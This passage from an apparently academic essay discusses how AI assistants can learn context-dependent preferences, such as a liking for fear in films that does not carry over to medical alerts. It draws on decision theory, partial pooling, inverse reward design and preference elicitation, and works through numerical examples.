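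In the second example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Economists call this menu dependence, because what it means to choose an option depends on the other options on the menu. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the plate of cake determines which slice is the polite one, while the guest learns something new about the host from the offer of cocaine.

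Film menus could have both effects. A viewer choosing for a group of friends might pick the second most frightening film, whatever the films are, to avoid seeming timid or reckless. Another might find footage of real executions listed among the horror films and close the application. A learner that ignored the rest of the menu would infer that the first viewer has no stable preference for how frightening a film is and that the second no longer likes horror.

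Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which hold in all circumstances, and non-basic ones, which hold only in some, helps describe such a learner's mistake. Pitis and colleagues warn that training on non-basic judgments can build the judges' unstated assumptions into a model. However many choices agree with a judgment, they cannot show that it is basic, because the next context might reverse it, and one reversal is enough to show that it is non-basic. A developer therefore has good reason to assume that a learned taste for fear is non-basic, and then has to work out which circumstances matter.

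### Broome's rule and its critics

The usual way to defend the polite guest is to describe her options differently. If they are "the largest slice" and "the second-largest slice", she makes the same choice both times. But redescription can make any set of choices look consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor who cares only about his return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences are circular, but the circle disappears if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes. A reward model with a new context for every choice removes inconsistencies in the same way, and could fit a viewer who chose at random just as well as one with firm tastes.

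The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely to divide outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, Maurice prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, then staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences no longer form a circle.

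Broome also offered a second version, which *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) distinguishes from the first. It lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless there is a good reason to prefer one. In a reward model, the first version would mean leaving out an irrelevant feature, and the second would mean giving it a weight of zero. Either way, fear in a cinema and fear in a street would have separate values, because real danger is a good reason to prefer the cinema, but fear would have the same value on a Monday as on a Tuesday.

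The main objection is that the rule brings value judgments into the description of the choice. Someone has to decide which preferences are rational before the learner can describe the options. Broome accepted this, and used it to argue against the view, associated with Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself. But the judgments can be hard to make. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it changes the outcome's value, which the rule was supposed to help decide. A developer who applied the rule could also overrule someone who has a good reason for their preference. For example, a father whose children stay with him on Mondays may not want to be frightened on the one night he has to look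 after them.

Another philosopher, James Dreier, objected that a reason that would make someone's choices rational may not be the reason they had, and suggested asking them. Maurice would be asked whether he would rather stay at home, if the alternative had been Rome, than go mountaineering. Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Dreier's question would miss her reason because it is about home and the mountains. An assistant could make a similar mistake by asking only whether a viewer cares that a film is fictional, when that viewer cares about having friends in the room.

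Baccelli and Mongin think the best proposed rule is to treat two outcomes as different when the person actually prefers one to the other, but they doubt that people can always confirm the distinctions a theorist draws. Most people could say whether they mind being frightened by a message from their doctor, but few could say exactly how regret affects their choice between two complicated gambles. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity hold only in some domains. That may solve the philosophical problem, but a developer would still have to decide where each domain ends.

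### Explaining choices by reasons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain a person's choices by the properties that matter to them. A property can belong to an option, such as the size of a piece of fruit, or to the context, such as the smell of chocolate. It can also depend on how the two relate, such as whether an apple is the last one in the basket. The person sees each option as a bundle of the properties that matter to them in that context, and picks the option whose bundle they rank highest. Their ranking of bundles is the same in every context.

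Context can therefore change either which properties an option has or which properties the chooser cares about. Polite Pauline, one of their invented characters, likes big fruit but never takes the last of its kind if she can avoid it. She cares about the same properties everywhere, but whether a piece of fruit is polite to take depends on the basket. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget about politeness. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, both take an apple. If somebody adds a small chocolate-covered pear, Pauline still takes an apple, but William takes the banana.

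The example viewer may, like Pauline, always care whether a frightening thing is fiction they chose. Or, like William, the viewer may start to care about excitement instead of threats after settling on the sofa in the evening. Film choices in the evening and alert choices in the daytime fit both explanations. The explanations differ if an alarming health alert arrives halfway through a film, because the viewer would rather have had a calm alert under the first but would welcome the alarming one under the second.

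Dietrich and List proved that any choices with an explanation of William's kind also have one of Pauline's kind, although it may need an implausibly long list of properties. So choices alone cannot show whether cinema fear and street fear are one outcome or two. An assistant needs the explanation that still works in a new context.

Their framework has two safeguards against explaining everything. A theorist who claims that a person cares about different things in two contexts must name a property on which the contexts differ. The theorist must also choose a sensible list of properties in advance. If the list includes properties like "this option in this context", the framework can explain any choices but predicts nothing new, as in Herb's case.

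They then describe three ways to predict choices in new contexts, each bolder than the last.

| Method | When it makes a prediction | What must be true for it to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The new context offers the same bundles of properties as an old one, including properties that don't matter to the person | The person's choices can still be explained by reasons |
| Semi-courageous | The context has the same properties as an old one, and the options look the same in the respects that matter to the person | The reasons found so far still apply |
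| Courageous | As above, but only context properties known to affect what the person cares about need to match | No new context property changes what the person cares about |

The learner that records only fear makes a courageous prediction. All its evidence comes from films, so it has no record of context making a difference, and it can't distinguish an alarming alert from a horror film. It therefore predicts that the viewer will choose the alert. A semi-courageous learner that also recorded whether the options were fiction would make no prediction, because it would have no record of the viewer choosing between options that weren't fiction. Dietrich and List give the example of a shopper whose past choices never included luxury goods, so nobody could tell from those choices whether the presence of luxury goods would change what the shopper cares about.

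### Borrowing evidence from related contexts

A learner that makes no prediction is safe but not very useful, and most contexts will partly resemble earlier ones. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off, in which a more specific context makes preferences easier to predict but is harder to infer. Dividing choices into finer contexts also leaves less data for each one. If a viewer picks horror 73% of the time, an estimate from 100 choices has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Splitting those choices evenly across ten contexts raises the standard error of each estimate to about 14 points. With one choice per context, every estimate is either 0% or 100%.

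Statisticians use partial pooling to avoid having to choose between one context and many. Each context keeps its own estimate but borrows from related ones:

estimate = n/(n + k) × own average + k/(n + k) × average of related contexts

Here n is the number of choices observed in the context, and k sets how strongly the learner relies on related contexts. When k = 0, the learner estimates each context from its own choices alone, and when k is very large, all the related contexts get nearly the same estimate.

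If k = 8 and the viewer has visited a haunted house twice, the viewer's own choices there get a weight of 2/10 = 0.2, whereas 100 film choices get 100/108 ≈ 0.93 in the estimate for films. Suppose the haunted house has a frightening route and a mild one, and the viewer took the mild one both times. The viewer's own average for the frightening route is 0% and the average in related contexts is 73%, so the estimate is 0.8 × 73% ≈ 58%. After 20 visits with the same result, it would be 21%. The learner first treats haunted houses much like horror films, then gives more weight to the viewer's choices there as visits accumulate.

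The right k depends on how much the contexts differ. In the simplest model, k is the variance of single choices within a context divided by the variance of the true averages between contexts. For choices made 73% of the time, the variance of a single choice is 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20. A k of 8 then implies a variance of 0.025 between contexts, or a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which seems reasonable for different kinds of horror entertainment. But the viewer's rates for films and alerts are 73% and 12%, so k would be about 1.6 for a group containing only those two. The learner can't estimate k from film choices alone, because measuring how much contexts differ requires choices from several of them.

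When there are no choices in a context, n = 0 and the estimate is the average of the related contexts for any positive k, so it depends entirely on which contexts the developer treats as related. An assistant that groups medical warnings with horror films predicts that the viewer will choose the alarming warning 73% of the time. If it groups them with frightening news, which the viewer chooses 12% of the time, it predicts 12%.

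### Which contexts should share evidence

One option is to group contexts that look or sound alike, such as those whose descriptions use similar words. A horror film set in a hospital would then be grouped with a medical warning, and a war film with war news. The alternative is to group contexts by why the person might welcome the fear. The table does this for the example viewer, assuming that they enjoy the excitement of a threat that cannot hurt them. The groupings are based on argument, not on an experiment.

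| Context | What the viewer wants from it | Where to borrow evidence about fear |
|---|---|---|
| Horror films | Excitement without danger | Horror games |
| Horror games | The same, plus a test of skill | Horror films |
| True-crime podcasts | Perhaps to understand real crimes | Horror films only if the viewer watches them for similar reasons |
| War news | To know what is happening | Medical warnings, but only about wording |
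| Medical warning | To know what to do | War news, but only about wording |

The assistant should share much of its evidence between games and films, but not all of it. A player has to act, and may find it more frightening to open a door than to watch somebody else open it. The protective frame may also differ, since a player can rely on skill where a viewer relies on distance. Partial pooling allows for these differences, because enough choices of games will outweigh what the assistant learned from films.

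People want information from both war news and medical warnings, and fear comes with it, so someone who dislikes lurid headlines will probably dislike lurid health alerts, even though the subjects differ. Choices about war news support few other conclusions about medical warnings, because a patient can book a blood test but can do very little about a distant war. A decision to stop reading war news is therefore almost no evidence about whether to send that person a reminder to book a test.

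True-crime podcasts are the hardest to group, because they share murder and suspense with horror films but concern real victims. Suppose the viewer has twice chosen between a gruesome episode and a milder one, picking each kind once. With k = 8, grouping podcasts with films gives an estimate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 73% ≈ 68% for the gruesome episode. Grouping them with frightening news gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12% ≈ 20%. With only two choices, the estimate depends mostly on the grouping, and the assistant has little evidence to check whether that grouping is right. After 100 podcast choices with the same even split, the estimates would be 52% and 47%.

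The assistant should therefore pool contexts according to a person's reasons for welcoming the feeling. Someone who watches horror films out of curiosity about how people behave in danger may want the same thing from true crime podcasts, so their film choices are good evidence about whether they would like the podcasts. The same choices are much weaker evidence if the viewer wants a safe thrill. These two viewers could have watched exactly the same films, so the assistant should not group contexts the same way for everyone.

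This assumes the assistant can find out the reasons. When several explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest using what people say, or measurements of how they respond to particular properties. They also suggest that people may know what they care about in a situation better than they know what made them care about it. A viewer may report wanting excitement without noticing that they want it only when friends are there.

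It also assumes that a reason works in roughly the same way wherever it applies, and that the person endorses it. William's hunger for the banana explains his choice, but he might be ashamed of it once the smell of chocolate has gone. The same urge may lead someone to watch crash videos and footage of a war, and they may regret watching both. Grouping the two kinds of video would then improve an assistant's predictions but not its recommendations.

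## Acting and asking in untested situations

However a developer groups contexts, an assistant will eventually have to act in one where it hasn't seen the user make any choices. The film-trained assistant faces this the first time it has to remind the viewer about a blood test. It must choose a wording without knowing which one the viewer would prefer, and decide whether it is worth asking.

### Which alert to send first

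Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about the viewer. Under hypothesis A, fear is worth +1 everywhere. Under hypothesis B, which is true of the example viewer, fear is worth +1 in a chosen film and −2 anywhere else. Both hypotheses predict the same film choices, so observing those choices never changes the odds between A and B.

A calm alert is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability of A, the expected value of an alarming alert is

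p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. At even odds it is −0.5, so the assistant should send the calm alert even though it knows nothing about the viewer's taste in alerts. The threshold rises with the possible harm. If fear outside films were worth −10 under B, p would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

This result depends on p, which the developer chooses. A developer who favours simple explanations might give A a starting probability of 80%, because A needs one weight and B needs two. The alarming alert would then have an expected value of +0.4, and the assistant would send it. A worst-case planner avoids this by ignoring p and scoring each option by its lowest value under any hypothesis. That value is −2 for the alarming alert and 0 for the calm one, so the planner sends the calm alert as long as B remains possible.

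### A reward as evidence about its setting

A worst-case planner is only as careful as its list of hypotheses, and an assistant that takes R = f as the truth never lists B. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, gave a reason to list it. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt. The reward leaves out lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through some. They argue that the robot should treat what Alice wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about what she wants in the settings she had in mind. Their model of Alice is

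P(proxy reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the proxy earns in the training setting)

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training setting has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains Alice's proxy exactly as well as one that ignores it.

The same reasoning applies to the viewer. While browsing films, they might switch on a setting called "I like to be scared", which the application stores as R = f. The setting would serve them equally well on film evenings whether A or B is true, so the probability of A stays at its initial value.

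The calculation takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to compare Alice's proxy with every other reward she could have written and work out how it would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour her proxy leads to, with a higher β counting as more demonstrations. The robot then draws a set of plausible true rewards and takes the route with the best worst-case score across them.

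The experiments used small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design crossed lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. No people took part, and the rewards were weighted sums of features.

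One version of the test closely resembles the film problem. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training but disagreed about lava. Similarly, fear and chosen fiction occur together in every film choice, but a health alert can cause fear without any chosen fiction. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors recognized. An equally cautious assistant would frighten the viewer only with fiction the viewer had chosen.

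Worst-case planning depends on which outcome the developer assigns a value of 0. The calculation above gave the calm alert a value of 0. If the alarming alert is 0 instead, the calm one is worth −1 under A and +2 under B. Its worst case is now −1, so the planner sends the alarming alert, although nothing about the viewer has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tested several reference points, of which the typical outcome in training worked best. It would work here too. A horror film is worth +1 under both hypotheses on the original scale, so measured against it the calm alert is worth −1 either way, and the alarming one is worth 0 under A and −3 under B. The planner would therefore send the calm alert.

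### Learning a spread of values

The developer had to think of hypothesis B. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for hidden context, instead tries to find such disagreements in the choices themselves. The model gives every option a range of possible values. In the simpler version the range is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and

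P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A second version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced values, so it can represent an option that is good in one context and bad in another.

The spread can be a sign that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in value that the options' visible features account for. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for choices about helpfulness, 0.77 for choices about harmlessness, and 0.53 when they pooled the two without recording which was which. But a developer needs a comparable dataset to judge whether a score is low, because the second version scored 0.53 on the harmlessness choices alone and 0.41 on the pooled data.

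A system can also use the spread to be cautious, ranking options by a bad outcome instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, the value that an option falls below only 1% of the time.

| Model trained on the pooled choices | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
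| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both new models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their averages.

This would not help the film-trained assistant. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, and a record of film choices contains only one context. A model that receives only f must give the alarming alert the same range of values as the horror film, so it will accept both or reject both. Adding alerts to the record does not change that. If 20% of the choices then come from settings where fear is worth −2, the 1st percentile for a frightening option is −2, and the assistant stops recommending horror films as well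 as rejecting the alerts.

### The ghost story nobody gets

Now suppose the viewer asks for a ghost story to read in bed. They chose it and can stop reading, so A and B both make a frightening story worth +1. But the assistant has seen only film choices, and a careful developer might add hypothesis C, under which the viewer enjoys fear on a screen but finds it worth −2 on the page. If C has a probability of 5%, the expected value of a frightening story is

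0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85

and a story with no frights in it is worth 0. The worst-case planner scores the frightening story at −2 and writes a ghost story in which nothing frightening happens.

The request should be treated as evidence about C. If we model the viewer's request for a ghost story instead of a gentle one as an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice, it lowers the probability of C from 5% to 0.9%. A strict worst-case planner still refuses, because C is still possible. A planner that uses the 1st percentile would now write the ghost story, because 0.9% is just below its 1% cutoff. If C had started at 10%, the request would have lowered it only to 1.8%, and this planner would still write the gentle story.

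Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. They expected robots to need to ask follow-up questions.

### Choosing what to ask

The assistant could show the viewer two wordings of a reminder and ask which they would rather receive. The viewer picks the calm one with probability 27% under A and 88% under B. Starting from even odds, one choice of the calm alert lowers the probability of A to

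0.269 / (0.269 + 0.881) ≈ 23%

and a second lowers it to 9%. If the viewer picks the alarming alert first, A rises to 86%, and the assistant should change its wording.

That possibility makes the question worth asking. There is a 42.5% chance that the viewer picks the alarming alert, in which case later alarming alerts have an expected value of 0.58 each, so the answer is worth about 0.25 per later alert. This may justify an interruption if many alerts will follow. After one calm answer, a second question is much less useful, because even an alarming answer would raise the probability of A only back to 65%, just short of the two thirds needed to change the alert.

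In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) choose questions by how much they expect to learn about the true reward. They calculate this by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. The table applies this measure to A and B at even odds, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

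| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the truth about A and B were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film or quiet film? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Alarming alert or calm alert? | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The same fright from a chosen film or from an alert? | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Without the subtraction, an assistant would ask about whatever it found hard to predict. It would rate the film question nearly as highly as the others, even though all of its uncertainty about the answer comes from the viewer's inconsistency.

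The last question keeps the fear the same and changes the setting. A viewer of type A has no preference, while one of type B picks the film 95% of the time, so an answer of "film" lowers the probability of type A to 34%. In practice the answer would be even less informative, because most people have reasons unrelated to fear for preferring to watch a film over hearing about a blood test. A contextual feature query partly avoids this problem because it asks only about the fear and lets the person answer "equal".

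Holding fear fixed lets the assistant test the other differences between an alarming alert and a horror film one at a time. The alert is real, it arrives uninvited, and the viewer can't stop the threat by putting the phone down. The assistant might ask whether the viewer would still want the same ghost scene if it started automatically, or if it reconstructed a real death. The answers would help with news and haunted houses as well as alerts.

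Mindermann and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice will pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight from a sample list, and never notices that she left out the penalty for overnight flights. To find the gap, the method has her choose between a reward that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight, though neither is the best ticket on the list. In another form of the question, most of the reward's weights are fixed and she sets only one or a few.

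In tests with simulated users, questions chosen this way worked better than random questions and the original inverse reward design. One result applies directly to fear in fiction. When the true reward included products of features, like fc, a learner that assumed there were none became confident in the wrong answer. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in the environment it asks about, so some of the assistant's questions must be about alerts.

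### Being corrected from task to task

An assistant that does many jobs for one person will also collect evidence without asking for it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that does a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car, and the person also has a reward that the agent doesn't know and that applies to every task, such as consideration for other drivers. When the agent proposes something clearly worse than what the person would have done, the person shows it what to do.

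If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by repeated halving. In the viewer's case, the assistant would attach a bonus of known value to the alarming alert and see whether the viewer chooses the alert. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers reduce a range of 2 to about 0.002. This assumes the viewer never chooses by mistake. The example viewer makes mistakes 12% of the time with alerts, so the assistant would have to repeat its questions.

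If the tasks simply arrive, the agent may never identify the reward, but Amin and colleagues can limit its mistakes. It keeps a region of possible rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and cuts away about half the region after each correction. With d weights between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes that cost more than ε is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

For two weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 bad alerts. The real number would probably be much smaller, but this guarantee would do little to reassure a patient. A slightly clumsy reminder and a terrifying one also each count as one mistake.

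The proof requires the person's own reward to be the same in every task. The example viewer meets this condition if the features are f and fc, since the weights −2 and 3 hold everywhere. With f alone, no single weight fits both films and alerts. An assistant that repeatedly found this contradiction would have good reason to suspect a missing feature, which it could not learn from films alone.

### Timing the choice

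People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. If the boundaries are set so that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, and r is the difference in value, then

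average time = tanh(r/2) / (2r)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When r = 0 the average is 1/4, the longest possible.

| Choice between a frightening and a calm option | r | Chance of choosing the frightening one | Average time (model's units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, under A or B | +1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| Alerts, under A | +1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| Alerts, under B | −2 | 12% | 0.190 |
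| Alerts, if fear is worth −10 there | −10 | Less than 0.01% | 0.050 |

Timing film choices doesn't help, because A and B give the same value of r for films. For alerts, the times under A and B differ by less than a fifth, so the choice is the better clue. Response times are more useful for telling a viewer who dislikes alarming alerts from one who can't bear them. Both nearly always choose the calm alert, but the second viewer chooses it almost four times as fast. Sawarni and colleagues proved that when a learner uses choices alone, its error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times slows this growth considerably.

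Their experiments used simulated times, so they do not show that people behave like the model. Sun and colleagues used real times from the 42 people in the food study. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from each new person, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. They note that reliable times may be hard to collect.

Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to preference. Some people read slowly, and an alarming alert may be longer. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same person. Their method ranks the choices in each group by speed and trains the model to assign larger differences in value between the options when the choice was faster. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. An assistant should at least not compare the time someone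 spends on an alert with the time they spend browsing films, which many people enjoy doing slowly.

### Correcting the assistant in words

A viewer could settle the matter faster by telling the assistant it has misunderstood. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people could read and correct what a model had inferred about them. A language model listed reasons for choosing one film over another and condensed them into ten named dimensions, including suspense, humour and emotional depth. The researchers matched each dimension to a direction in the preference model's numerical representation. They asked 449 people to make 20 choices between films they might watch right now.

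One group only made choices. After each choice, the second group saw three inferences about their taste and could keep or remove each one. The third group could move each inference along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy for new film choices |
|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +6.8 percentage points |
| Adding kept or removed inferences | −0.7 (could be chance) |
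| Adding edits on the five-step scale | +2.6 |

The second and third rows show improvements over a model that already used the named dimensions. Edits helped most when the model had seen few choices.

People preferred the summaries that included their feedback, even in the keep-or-remove group, where the feedback had not improved predictions. A viewer's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile is accurate. The effect of keeping or removing inferences also depends on the topic, because it raised accuracy by 4.5 points in a parallel experiment on moral dilemmas.

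Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether what a model learns in one domain carries over to another, which is the problem in the viewer example. An inference like "you love suspense" would not help, because the viewer would truthfully keep it and the assistant could still write alarming alerts. The assistant has to state how widely it means to apply the preference, for example "you like being frightened by films and by health messages". Suppose viewers of type B reject this sentence 90% of the time and viewers of type A reject it 5% of the time. One rejection then lowers the probability that the viewer is type A from 50% to about 5%, a larger drop than two choices between alerts produce.

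### When the question creates the answer

All of these methods assume that the viewer already has a preference about alerts for the assistant to discover, but many people have never compared two ways of wording a blood test reminder. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often construct a preference during the conversation, and that an assistant should help them do it. It sorts the features of a product by what a person needs to form a view. For some features a question is enough, for others the person has to see examples, and for the rest they need an explanation.

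A study tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Everyone was unsure about at least one of ten features. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it does not show that people would have kept that preference a week later or been happier with the sweater.

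Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which assistants recommend clothes, books and films to simulated users who start with incomplete preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences at the start. After five rounds of conversation, however, the simulated users ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, exceeded 56% in any category in these conversations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but usually gave no explanations.

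A bare question is less useful to the film-trained assistant when some viewers have no settled view of alerts. If half of all viewers answer at random for this reason, one choice of the calm alert lowers the probability of A to 36% instead of 23%. Showing the two alerts side by side should work better than describing them, because the viewer can react to the actual words.

However, choices between examples can be misleading. A sample alert about an invented blood test gives the viewer the same protective frame as a horror film, because it is fictional and they can close it at any time. The alarming version may seem bracing or even funny, so the viewer might sincerely choose it and then hate it when the result is real. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking about a real reminder with little at stake, such as one for a dental check-up, though even that may not predict how the viewer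 will feel about a serious illness.

If people form preferences as they answer, the assistant's wording also influences what they come to prefer. A question that begins "since you enjoy being scared" invites the viewer to extend their taste in films to their health, and the assistant would then count an answer it had helped produce as evidence for A. Saracay and colleagues assume that a preference stays fixed once formed, but acknowledge that people may revise theirs. A viewer who picked blunt reminders while in good health may want gentler ones after a worrying test result, so the assistant should then treat the earlier answer as out of date and return to the calm wording until it can ask again.
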